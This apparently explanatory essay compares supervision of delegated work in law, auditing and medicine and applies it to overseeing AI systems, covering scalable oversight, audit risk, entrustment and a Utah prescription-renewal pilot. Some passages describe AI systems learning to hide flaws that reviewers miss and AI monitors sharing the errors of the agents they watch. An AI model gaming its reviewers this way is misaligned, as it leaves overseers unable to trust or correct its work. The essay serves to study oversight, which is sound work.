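# How professions decide how closely to review delegated work, and what AI oversight can borrow

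## Why delegated work is reviewed, and where AI strains the practice

Delegated work is work that one person or system does while another remains answerable for it. Senior lawyers, auditors and doctors sign off on far more of it than they could do or redo themselves, so their professions have developed rules about who reviews whose work, how closely, and when. People who use artificial intelligence (AI) now have a similar problem. AI systems produce code, research and analysis faster than anyone can read it, and some of that work is too difficult for its reviewers to check.

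### Three chains of review

A paralegal in an English law firm drafts the grounds for a judicial review, the document that explains to a court why a government decision was unlawful. A solicitor reads the draft, looks up the cases it cites, and signs the claim form. The paralegal has no authority to conduct litigation alone but may do the tasks involved on a solicitor's behalf, as the Court of Appeal's *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others* (2026) confirmed. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, makes good-practice suggestions in *Effective supervision*, including a protocol under which no court document leaves the firm without sign-off from a partner or senior solicitor.

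In an audit, a junior auditor might match each of forty purchase invoices to an order, a delivery note and a ledger entry, and record what agreed and what did not. A more experienced colleague reviews that record, and the engagement partner is responsible for the whole audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of US listed companies. Under its supervision standard, *AS 1201*, the reviewer evaluates whether the junior did and documented the work, whether the test met its objective, and whether the results support the conclusion. The partner must personally review enough documentation to judge the significant findings. The standard does not require anyone to match the invoices again.

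In medicine, a resident is a qualified doctor still training in a specialty. On an American ward, a resident examines a patient with pneumonia, chooses an antibiotic, and takes the plan to the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of that patient, who accepts or changes it. According to the *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) of the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits US residency programmes, the attending is ultimately responsible for the patient's care, although every physician shares in the responsibility. Senior residents also supervise junior ones, so there can be several levels of supervision, as in auditing.

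A reviewer checks delegated work. A supervisor, like the solicitor, the engagement partner and the attending, also directs the work and is accountable for it. The level of review is how closely someone checks the work, from approving every step to looking at occasional samples. Medical educators use the term "entrustment" for the decision to let someone do a given task under a stated level of supervision.

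All three chains also depend on escalation, in which the worker passes a case up to the supervisor instead of deciding it. The SRA describes standard processes in which every non-standard issue goes to the supervisor. Audit staff must bring significant accounting and auditing issues to the partner or to someone supervising on the partner's behalf, and residency programmes must specify when a resident has to contact a faculty member. Escalation saves a lot of reviewing time, but only if the worker can recognise when a case is too hard.

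### Who answers for the work

Professionals remain responsible for the tasks they delegate. Under the PCAOB's standard, a partner who asks others to help supervise an audit still has primary responsibility for the audit. This holds even when the person being supervised is more experienced. The SRA gives the example of a solicitor three years into practice who supervises an unauthorised colleague with twenty years' experience. The solicitor remains responsible and has to decide whether he or she is competent to supervise that colleague.

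*UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) shows how the principle works when a check fails. The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, was dealing with false citations of the kind that AI tools produce. In one of the two cases before it, a senior solicitor had put his name to a claim form accompanied by twenty pages of legal grounds. The judge who read them could not trace four of the authorities as cited. A "very junior caseworker" had drafted the grounds under the solicitor's supervision, as Legal Futures reported in *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*. The tribunal held that a solicitor who delegates work remains responsible for supervising it and ensuring its accuracy. It added that a supervisor who lets false cases through in a junior's work is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who makes the same mistake in his own. The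 SRA took a similar line in its August warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026). The Law Gazette reported that supervisors may be in breach of their duties if a junior's false citations reach a court without adequate review.

This responsibility does not amount to a guarantee that the work is right. In another English case from 2026, reported by Solicitor News, a solicitor admitted that he had not verified a paralegal's research. The judge criticised the lawyers but declined to start contempt proceedings because there was too little evidence that they had knowingly misled the court. In the United States, North Dakota Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants* requires a supervising lawyer to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that an assistant behaves properly.

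British medicine limits the delegator's accountability even more. *Delegation and referral*, guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, makes a doctor who delegates accountable for the decision to delegate, the instructions, the steps taken to keep the patient safe and, as the responsible clinician, the patient's overall management. A doctor who has done all this properly is not accountable for what the colleague then does or fails to do.

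The GMC's rule makes sense because the colleague is also accountable, usually to a regulator that can end their career. An AI system has no registration to lose, so when a doctor or lawyer hands it a task, someone else must take on the share of accountability that a human colleague would have carried. The SRA says an authorised individual keeps ultimate responsibility for any legal service delivered with AI assistance, but that leaves open how one person can check enough of the work to answer for it honestly.

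### What review is for

Review has three purposes, and a check that suits one of them may be nearly useless for another.

The most obvious purpose of review is to stop a bad item before it does harm. This requires prior approval, meaning review that must be finished before the work takes effect. Examples are the solicitor's sign-off before filing and the PCAOB's requirement that reviewers finish before the audit report's release date. Retrospective review happens after the work has taken effect. At the loosest of the ACGME's levels of supervision, the supervising physician reviews the resident's work and gives feedback after the patient has received the care. That is too late to stop a bad decision from affecting that patient, but it may help the next one.

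A supervisor also needs to know how good the work is as a whole, including the part nobody has looked at. The SRA wants supervisors to see enough of a person's work to be satisfied with its overall quality, partly because reviewing items one at a time hides some patterns. In one of its fictional case studies, paralegals advised home buyers from a template. The property developer changed its standard lease, but the firm did not update the template. The supervising partner looked at current work only when a paralegal brought her a tricky question, and the wrong advice went out for more than five years. Reviewing a handful of ordinary files would probably have exposed the problem, since the mistake was in routine advice that nobody thought to ask about.

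Reviewers can choose items by chance, as a random sample, or target the ones that look risky. The error rate in a random sample can be projected to the items nobody checked, but the rate in a targeted selection can't. Suppose that a firm sends out 1,000 documents, of which 20 contain a serious error. A random sample of 50 gives a rough estimate of the error rate, but on average it includes only one of the 20 bad documents. A targeted selection of 50 might include ten of them, but its error rate would then be 20%, when the firm's actual rate is 2%. Both methods also depend on the catch rate, which is the share of errors in reviewed work that the reviewer finds. A low catch rate makes either method unreliable.

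The remaining purpose is teaching. Under the ACGME's requirements, supervision must both ensure safe care for current patients and prepare residents to practise without supervision. Law firms told the SRA that supervisors who correct a draft with tracked changes should explain why they made them. Without an explanation, the paralegal may learn nothing from the corrections. Teaching also conflicts with the other purposes, because a resident who never decides anything alone makes few mistakes but does not learn to decide.

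### Too much to read, too hard to judge

AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to evaluate unaided. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which illustrated it with a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, the robot would learn to produce the result that would most please a user who had spent a few hours inspecting the office in detail. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designers rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user looks happy on walking in or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. These signals do not perfectly track what the user wants. One remedy the paper proposed was to show the robot its true score on only a small fraction of its attempts and have it learn which of the quicker signals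 predict that score.

In that example, the user can judge whether an office is clean and lacks only the time to check. Later researchers shifted the emphasis to AI systems' superior capability. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits the 2016 paper with raising this problem, although that paper mainly discussed the cost of checking. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* uses the term to mean weaker AI systems, rather than people, supervising stronger ones. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes the two difficulties: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and some AI behaviour is too complex to evaluate well.

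The two problems call for different remedies. Excess volume is the more familiar one. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied code changes in open-source projects from 224 organisations involved in AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the others. Another person still reviewed about 80% of changes without detected AI use, much as before, but for accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share reviewed fell from about half to below 30%.

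Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to say, and longer changes may contain more routine code. Still, the figures suggest that many projects have kept the approval step while reviewers give each line less thought. In another of the SRA's case studies, a law firm with a large volume of high-risk work similarly checks only a small sample because its supervisors cannot see every file. The SRA rejects this excuse and tells the firm to give supervision the resources it needs.

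More supervisors would help that firm, but not if they lacked the knowledge to judge the work. If an AI system wrote 200 lines of code to encrypt medical records, a hospital manager with no training in cryptography could read all of it in an afternoon and have no idea whether it was secure. Ten such managers would do no better. Checking a random sample would not help either, because sampling extends a reviewer's judgements about part of the work to the rest, and this manager cannot judge any of it. The manager needs a way to rely on someone else's expertise, or to break the question into parts that a non-expert can answer.

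AI can strain review through the volume of its work or the difficulty of understanding it, and which problem comes first depends on the kind of work. Bodkin and colleagues argue that in AI research, volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They know of no research on how to extend human oversight to such volumes, and no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Professional practice is useful here because lawyers and auditors have long had to supervise more work than they can read.

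The two difficulties can also make each other worse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a dilemma in which reliance on AI erodes the expertise people need to oversee it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A reviewer who stops reading the work because there is too much of it may be unable to judge it after a few years. The professions have some protection against this. Most attending physicians, for example, were once residents and had to write treatment plans themselves.

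Using AI to check AI is the natural response to both difficulties, but it risks correlated errors, which tend to occur together, across items or reviewers, because they share a cause. Two copies of one model may misread the same contract in the same way, so the second copy's agreement is weak evidence that the reading is right. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the related point that agents monitoring other agents are exposed to the same risks as the agents they watch.

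### When the verdict trains the worker

AI changes the teaching purpose of review more than the other two. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, receives a numerical score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score often comes from a reviewer's verdict, or from a second model trained to predict such verdicts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) treats scalable oversight as a problem of giving accurate training signals on tasks too complex for people to verify directly.

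When a reviewer's judgments are used to train an AI system, the system also learns from the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose a system produces 1,000 answers in training, 100 of them are flawed, and the reviewer catches 70% of the flawed ones, so thirty pass. If these were documents leaving a law firm, the harm would be thirty bad documents, but in training the system is also rewarded thirty times for flawed work. Those thirty answers are unlikely to be a random sample of the flawed ones, because they contain the flaws this reviewer tends to miss. A robot that scores well whenever no dirt is visible can learn to hide dirt instead of removing it, and flaws in work shaped to please reviewers in this way are harder to catch later.

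Human trainees pick up their supervisors' mistakes too. But a paralegal who receives a wrong correction can ask about it, or hear otherwise from another solicitor, and the damage is mostly limited to one person's work. A trained model may run as thousands of copies, all with the same bad habit. A review error that a law firm could tolerate may therefore do much more harm in training, even if the reviewer is equally careful in both.

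### The order of decisions

A reviewer without time to check everything must first judge how much harm a mistake would do, since that determines whether the work can go out before anyone has looked at it. The reviewer should then consider how much evidence there is that this person or system does this particular task well, before deciding how many items to check and which ones. The reviewer also has to know how many errors the check catches, and somebody may need to check the reviewer.

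All of this assumes that the reviewer can recognise good work by looking at it. Auditors and judges often cannot, and have developed ways to rely on experts whose work they could not do themselves. AI researchers are trying other methods, such as debate, in which competing systems argue in front of a human judge. Reviewers have limited time for all these checks and must divide it among them.

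## Matching review to the risk of the task

The risk of a task depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. Auditors, lawyers and doctors all review risky work more closely, but only auditors have a formula for how closely to review it.

### The auditor's arithmetic

Paragraph .06 of AS 1201, the PCAOB's supervision standard, lists four factors that should determine how closely supervisors watch their team: the company's nature, including its size and complexity; each person's assigned work; the risks of material misstatement; and each person's knowledge, skill and ability. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to someone relying on the company's accounts. A note to the paragraph singles out the risks of material misstatement and states that the extent of supervision should match them. A junior auditor who tests revenue at a company under pressure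 to meet its sales target should therefore get more supervision than one who counts the petty cash.

The same risk determines how thoroughly the auditors test the accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. It depends on the risk of material misstatement, which is the chance that the accounts are materially wrong before the audit, and on detection risk, which is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss a material misstatement. The auditor can assess the risk of misstatement but not change it, because it comes from the company. The auditor does control detection risk, and needs to keep it lower when misstatement is more likely.

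In its simplest form, the audit risk model multiplies the two:

audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. If the risk of misstatement is 50%, detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.50, or 10%. If the risk of misstatement is 20%, detection risk can rise to 25%. The table applies the same target to 1,000 similar accounts.

| Risk of misstatement | Misstated accounts | Share the auditor may miss | Misstated accounts missed |
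|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| 50% | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| 20% | 200 | 25% | 50 |
| 10% | 100 | 50% | 50 |

The auditor can therefore do much weaker tests on the safer accounts and still let through no more bad ones.

The risk of misstatement has two components. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. It is higher for the value of a half-finished building than for a bank balance, because the building's value depends on estimates. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch a misstatement in time.

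An appendix to *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's audit sampling standard, puts these components into a longer formula. In one example, inherent risk is 100% and the company's controls would miss half of all misstatements. Analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's figures with a forecast from last year's, would miss 30% of what the controls missed. That leaves 15% of misstatements undetected, so to reach a 5% target, the auditor's tests of individual items may miss up to a third of those. If the earlier checks leave less than 5%, the auditor may not need to test individual items at all.

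Auditors lower detection risk by changing the nature, timing or extent of their tests. Asking customers to confirm what they owe gives better evidence than reading the company's own invoices. Riskier work may therefore need a different kind of check as well as more checking.

The percentages look more exact than they are. AS 2315 describes the assessments of control risk and analytical procedures as subjective, and it says the model leaves out some factors that matter, although some auditors find it useful for planning. The multiplication is also correct only if detection risk is the share of misstatements the tests miss among those that got past the company's controls, and these may be the hardest to find. Suppose the tests miss 10% of misstatements in general but 40% of those that got past the controls. With a 50% risk of misstatement, audit risk is then 20%, four times the target. Correlated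 errors between two copies of an AI system can have the same effect.

Auditors must test a company's controls before relying on them. If they don't, they set control risk at the maximum and plan the audit as though the controls would catch nothing.

### Law firms after Mazur

For about six months, English litigators worked under a court ruling that whether they could delegate the conduct of a case did not depend on how closely they supervised it. The ruling arose from a claim for unpaid legal fees against Julia Mazur and another client of the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. As Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026) explains, a second firm issued the claim online, and a man without a practising certificate signed the particulars. This led to a challenge that he was conducting litigation unlawfully.

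The High Court ruled on 16 September 2025 that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. The Law Society and the Solicitors Regulation Authority had both argued for this distinction. Conducting litigation without authorisation is a criminal offence, so the ruling meant that routine delegation might be a crime, as the law firm Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* noted.

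The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 31 March 2026, and its summary for the press and public, *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), gives the reasoning. The statute makes it an offence for an unauthorised person to "carry on the conduct of litigation". The court held that the "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, and that to "carry on" that conduct means to direct and control the tasks and take responsibility for them. A solicitor who delegates the tasks but keeps control and responsibility is therefore the person carrying on the litigation. Solicitors had long delegated work on this basis, and the court cited a case from 1883.

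The court also said that some circumstances call for a high level of control, where the solicitor must approve steps before staff take them. In routine cases, regular meetings with the worker and sampling of the work may be enough. Solicitors Journal's *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* gives standard debt recovery claims as an example of routine work.

Without appropriate supervision, both the worker and the solicitor still commit an offence, according to the legal blog Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026). Lady Justice Andrews said the question is whether the worker is "in truth" acting on the solicitor's behalf. The court left the details of proper supervision to the regulators. Coupland, who heads the legal executives' institute that brought the successful appeal, writes in *Mazur* (2026) that nobody will appeal further.

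The SRA's new guidance, published in June 2026, runs to 24 pages, up from nine, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. Under the guidance, firms should consider the harm a mistake could do, including whether a client could lose their life or liberty (for example through imprisonment or deportation), whether there would be much scope for redress, and whether the client is vulnerable. They should also consider how much judgement the work takes, since work that requires more of it usually carries more risk of error than routine administration. Other factors are the worker's experience and workload, the supervisor's other commitments, and whether the two work in the same place.

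For high-risk work, the supervisor might need some awareness of every file. For standardised, low-risk work, a small sample may be reasonable, provided it includes work the supervisee has not asked the supervisor to check. A supervisor may need to see only the final version of a piece of advice, but should follow a complex matter as it develops.

The level of review can also vary within a single case. One of the SRA's fictional firms handles low-value injury claims from road accidents, and one solicitor there supervises three legal executives and five paralegals. The staff draft letters to medical experts from templates that the solicitor controls, and they summarise the experts' reports. The solicitor alone decides whether a report is good enough and whether it supports the claim. This leaves the solicitor's time for the decisions most likely to affect the outcome.

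Two other case studies concern firms with more work than their supervisors can review. Firm K checked only a small sample of its high-risk files and blamed its volume of work. The SRA said such a sample could not show whether quality was satisfactory across so many different matters, or reveal risks to clients in time. At Firm H, a solicitor with a full caseload supervises ten paralegals and looks at their work every few months. The SRA calls this ineffective too, and it does not say that the paralegals' work is high-risk, so even routine work apparently needs more than an occasional look.

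Firm K's argument does not meet the SRA's standard. The SRA does count a supervisor's available time as a risk factor, but it treats a lack of time as a reason to give each supervisor fewer people, not a reason to review high-risk work less closely. Under the same standard, a firm whose AI system drafted asylum appeals faster than its solicitors could review them would have to slow the system down, hire more solicitors or use the system for lower-risk work.

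This is a demanding standard. Firm K does legal aid work, and if it cannot afford more supervisors and takes fewer cases, some people may have no lawyer at all, which could be worse for them than having a poorly supervised one. The SRA's case study does not discuss that possibility.

### The key portion of an operation

In American teaching hospitals, a payment rule sets one minimum for supervision. When a resident helps provide a service, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays for the senior doctor's part only if that doctor is present for the "key portion" of the service (42 CFR 415.172, as of January 2025, reproduced on FindLaw).

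For surgery and other high-risk or complex procedures, the teaching physician must be present for all critical portions and immediately available the rest of the time. The physician does not have to be there while the resident opens and closes the surgical field. If the procedure uses an endoscope, a camera that doctors pass into the body, the physician must be present for the entire viewing.

A senior doctor who is in the room can stop a mistake before it happens, which a later review of the notes cannot do. But a surgeon watching one operation can do little else. The exemption for opening and closing saves some of the surgeon's time. The regulation doesn't explain why endoscopy has no similar exemption, but a resident could miss a growth at any point in the viewing, so no part is obviously safe for the senior doctor to skip.

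The senior doctor also decides which parts are critical, according to *Teaching Physicians*, guidance from Palmetto GBA, a company that administers Medicare claims. Being physically present means being in the same room. Medicare for a time accepted presence by video in all teaching settings. The general allowance now covers only virtual appointments, with the patient, resident and physician in separate places, according to the 2026 *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

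The rule is only partial evidence of what safe supervision requires, because it sets conditions for payment and serves partly to stop senior doctors from charging for work they had no part in. But it shows how a supervisor can attend closely to the dangerous parts of a task without watching all of it.

### Reviewing what AI produces

US lawyers' organisations disagree about whether some AI work can safely get less review. In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national association of US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512, which makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. A tool designed for legal practice, or one that performs a discrete task such as generating ideas, may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has good reason from past experience to rely on it. In the ABA's example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large number of contracts,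 and has found its summaries accurate when checked against a smaller set, does not necessarily have to read the rest.

Mississippi's bar adopted the ABA's wording on legal tools. An article in the National Law Review that quotes the passage calls the guidance "wrong". One problem is that a tool's purpose is a poor guide to how much harm its mistakes could do. A lawyer could use the same research tool for a newsletter and for a brief in a deportation case. The guidance's example of generating ideas is easier to defend, because the lawyer will presumably think about each idea before acting on it.

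More recent guidance comes closer to requiring lawyers to check everything. The National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) reports that Alabama's bar expects lawyers to verify all AI-generated legal analysis and citations. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice and filings. In May, LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) reported that California's bar had also proposed changing its formal rules, though the process was still at an early stage.

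A lawyer can't tell from reading a draft which citations are invented, and looking one up usually takes a few minutes at most, so there is a good argument for checking them all. But checking everything becomes impractical as output grows. If an AI system produced 300 short documents a day, a lawyer who spent two minutes on each would need ten hours to read them.

California's guidance also says that lawyers need to oversee a system more closely as it becomes more autonomous. This is sensible, because a system that can act on its own may do harm before anyone has read its work. But it is hard to combine with a duty to approve everything, since people usually give a system more autonomy to spend less time approving what it does.

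The SRA requires "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement" for work produced with AI but does not say how much review is appropriate. A firm could use the SRA's general risk factors. Those about harm to clients apply to AI unchanged, but it is less clear how a firm should treat factors such as the worker's experience, workload and location.

Audit regulators have mostly relied on existing duties. In July 2024 the PCAOB's staff reported that, according to audit firms, the person using a generative AI tool remained responsible for the result, and senior staff had the same duty to review it as before. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reported in June 2025 that the largest audit firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality. Without that monitoring, a firm would have little basis for deciding which uses of the tools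 need closer review.

### Actions that nobody can undo

An AI agent can do harm through its actions as well as its writing. *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (National Law Review, 2026) argues that a lawyer who supervises one must therefore also control what it is allowed to do.

State bars have begun to set different limits on AI systems for different tasks. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reports that Oregon's bar allows agents, with qualifications, to deal with prospective clients on their own. The State Bar of California says that lawyers must not let an AI system file documents or communicate with a court autonomously. A lawyer can often fix a clumsy exchange with a prospective client by phone, but a false statement to a court may damage the client's case and the lawyer's career.

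AI developers have made similar distinctions. Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, could look through websites freely but was meant to ask the user before completing a purchase or sending an email. Early versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could read a project's files without permission but by default asked before editing them or running most commands.

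Both products ask for approval mainly before actions that change something, especially if the change is hard to reverse. The advantage of this approach is that users can tell an action is irreversible, such as sending an email, without having to judge the quality of the agent's work.

Whether an action is reversible can depend on circumstances. Deleting a file is a serious problem only if there is no backup. Reading a file changes nothing, but an agent that can read confidential files and send messages could leak them. California's guidance therefore tells lawyers to limit what agents can access. Reversible mistakes still do harm if nobody notices them. The SRA's fictional conveyancing firm could have corrected any of its letters about leases if it had known the advice was wrong.

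### Who decides how risky the task is?

Someone has to assess the risk before any of these methods can work. A surgeon who has done an operation many times knows where it tends to go wrong. Auditors gather evidence about the company before they decide how much to test.

When a firm relies on escalation, however, the worker has to assess the risk. The conveyancing paralegals did not escalate the changes to the lease because they did not realize they needed to read it. An AI agent that decides when to ask for approval may fail in the same way. If it misunderstands what a command does, it is also likely to misjudge how dangerous the command is.

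Underestimating a task's risk can undo much of the benefit of review. Suppose an auditor puts the risk of misstatement at 20% when it is really 50%. To meet a 5% target for audit risk, the auditor designs tests that may miss 25% of misstatements, but the actual audit risk is 12.5%. The auditor might notice the problem because the tests would find more misstatements than expected, but a reviewer who cannot recognise the errors would get no such warning.

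Firms also have a financial reason to call work low-risk, since close supervision is expensive. The SRA expects them to be able to show the reasons for their supervision arrangements, so an outsider at least has stated reasons to challenge. It also advises firms to sample work that nobody has flagged, which helps because a serious error in supposedly safe work suggests that the firm has misjudged the risk.

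People without technical expertise can still assess how much harm a mistake could do. The hospital manager faced with encryption code, for example, knows that it protects medical records and that nobody can make leaked records private again. Non-experts can also easily tell whether a document will go to a court or whether an agent can spend money. An organisation can therefore decide in advance that certain kinds of work always need close review, instead of leaving the decision to the agent or a busy reviewer.

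The likelihood of a mistake is much harder for the manager to judge. One option is to assume the worst, as auditors do with controls they haven't tested. In the audit model, a 100% risk of error and a 5% target mean that the reviewer may miss only one error in twenty. A manager who can't tell secure code from insecure code will miss nearly all of them, so the chance of ending up with flawed code is about the same as the chance that the AI system wrote flawed code.

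Calling the task high-risk therefore helps only if it changes what the manager does next. The manager could hire a cryptographer to review the code, or keep it away from real patients' records until one has reviewed it. It would also help to know how often this system has written secure code before.

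## Matching review to the worker's proven competence

Supervisors usually review a person's work less closely once that person has a good record on the task. Medical training has some of the most detailed rules for this, because hospitals must turn graduates who may do very little alone into specialists who work unsupervised, and the graduates learn on real patients.

### Trust one task at a time

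In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors should ask which tasks they can delegate to a trainee, as well as whether the trainee is competent in general. He called these tasks entrustable professional activities (EPAs), meaning work that a supervisor can leave to a trainee who has shown the competence to do it. Handing over a patient at the end of a shift is an EPA, but communication isn't, because it is a quality of the person and can't be delegated. In 2014 the Association of American Medical Colleges listed thirteen EPAs, such as recognising a patient who needs urgent care, that new graduates should be able to do on their first day of residency without a supervisor in the room.

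Ten Cate's scale has five levels of supervision for each task. The ACGME has three, which match the middle of his scale fairly well.

| Level | What the trainee may do | Nearest ACGME level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch, but not do the task | None |
| 2 | Do it with the supervisor present | Direct supervision |
| 3 | Do it with the supervisor nearby and ready to come | Indirect supervision |
| 4 | Do it alone, with any review afterwards | Oversight |
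| 5 | Supervise others who do it | None |

Under the ACGME's rules, first-year residents must begin under direct supervision. Indirect supervision means the senior doctor is not watching but is immediately available to give advice or come to the bedside. Unlike ten Cate's scale, the ACGME's has no separate level for supervising others. More importantly, the ACGME's levels describe how closely someone supervises the care of a particular patient, while ten Cate's describe what a trainee has earned permission to do. A resident can be at level 4 on ten Cate's scale for one procedure and level 2 for another at the same time.

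Attendings make some entrustment decisions on the spot, such as whether a resident may treat a particular patient tonight. The decision depends on the resident, how sick the patient is, how busy the ward is, and who the attending is. Sterkenburg and colleagues (2010), in *When Do Supervising Physicians Decide to Entrust Residents With Unsupervised Tasks?*, found that anaesthetists disagreed about how early in training they would hand over the same tasks.

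A formal entrustment decision gives the trainee standing permission to do a task under a stated level of supervision. A committee usually makes the decision, using observations from many supervisors, so one lenient or hostile attending has less influence.

### What supervisors weigh besides skill

Supervisors see only part of a trainee's work and rely on the trainee's account of the rest. *Point-of-Care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work* (Kennedy and colleagues, 2008) found that when hospital supervisors decided how much independence to allow, they considered trainees' knowledge and skill, but also whether trainees were conscientious, told the truth and knew their own limits. *The Ingredients of a Rich Entrustment Decision* (Ten Cate and Carrie Chen, 2020) gives a similar list and adds agency, meaning that the trainee takes the initiative when something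 needs doing.

These qualities matter because they determine which problems a supervisor hears about. If a resident who can't find a pulse writes down a normal one, the attending has no reason to check. A slightly clumsy resident who calls for help early may be safer to leave unsupervised than a skilful one who never calls.

### One resident learns one procedure

Suppose a first-year resident is learning to place a central line, a thin tube, into a large vein in the neck. The needle can hit the artery beside the vein or puncture a lung. At level 1, the resident watches several placements and practises on a simulator. At level 2, she places lines herself while the attending stands next to her, watches the ultrasound screen and takes over if the needle goes off course.

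After a few months, several attendings have watched her succeed. One night an attending lets her place a line in a stable patient while he works at the desk outside. He has decided on the spot to use level 3, for that patient only. The next patient's blood clots poorly, so a slip would be much more dangerous, and the attending comes back into the room even though his opinion of her skill hasn't changed.

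A week later she hits the artery. She recognises it at once, presses on the site and calls for help, and the patient is fine. The attendings watch her next few lines from inside the room. They have learned that she can still miss, but that she notices and reports it when she does. In her second year a committee reads all the observations and grants level 4 for central lines in adults. By her third year she is teaching the procedure, which is level 5, but she still needs direct supervision to insert a chest drain.

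A count of past procedures would be a simpler but worse test of competence. *Residents' Procedural Experience Does Not Ensure Competence* (Barsuk et al., 2017) found that residents who had done a procedure many times often still fell short of the passing standard on a simulator.

### When to relax review and when to tighten it

Attendings can step in again whenever they like, but ten Cate's scale has no rule for how many bad results should move a trainee down a level. Factories have such a rule in ISO 2859-1, an international standard for buyers who receive batch after batch of goods from the same supplier. It sets how many items to inspect in each batch and how many defective ones to tolerate. Inspection begins at the normal level and then depends on the supplier's results. The rules below are from the 1999 edition.

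| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two batches fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | A long run of very good batches, steady production, and approval from whoever is responsible |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened to stopped | Five batches in total fail under tightened inspection |

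For example, a buyer receives fuses in batches of 1,000 and sets the quality limit at 1% defective. Under normal inspection, the buyer tests 80 fuses and accepts the batch if no more than two are bad. Under tightened inspection, the buyer still tests 80 but accepts the batch only if no more than one is bad. If 3% of the fuses are defective, about 57% of batches pass normal inspection and about 30% pass tightened inspection. To qualify for reduced inspection, in which the buyer tests only 32 fuses, the supplier needs ten batches in a row with at most one bad fuse in each sample of 80.

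A supplier therefore needs ten excellent batches to earn the smaller sample and loses it after one failure. Tightened inspection also leads to more returned goods, which gives the supplier a reason to fix problems at the factory.

A law firm could treat each week's routine letters as a batch and apply the same rules to a paralegal or an AI system. The paralegal would probably want to avoid tightened review, but an AI system would have no such incentive unless its developer felt the consequences. The rules also depend on next week's work coming from much the same process as last week's, which is why irregular production is enough to end reduced inspection.

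### An AI system that renews prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot that allows an AI system from Doctronic, a New York start-up, to renew prescriptions. State officials described the pilot as the first of its kind in the country (Medical Economics, 2026). The system covers about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

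A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed medicines, and asks the patient about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. It then recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor.

The pilot relaxes review in three phases. News reports disagree about the details, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, settles them:

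- **Phase one:** for the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase two:** for the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
- **Phase three:** doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Some reports said doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, but the agreement counts 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two, although the agreement requires review of all of them. Utah planned to move from prior approval to full retrospective review and then to sampling.

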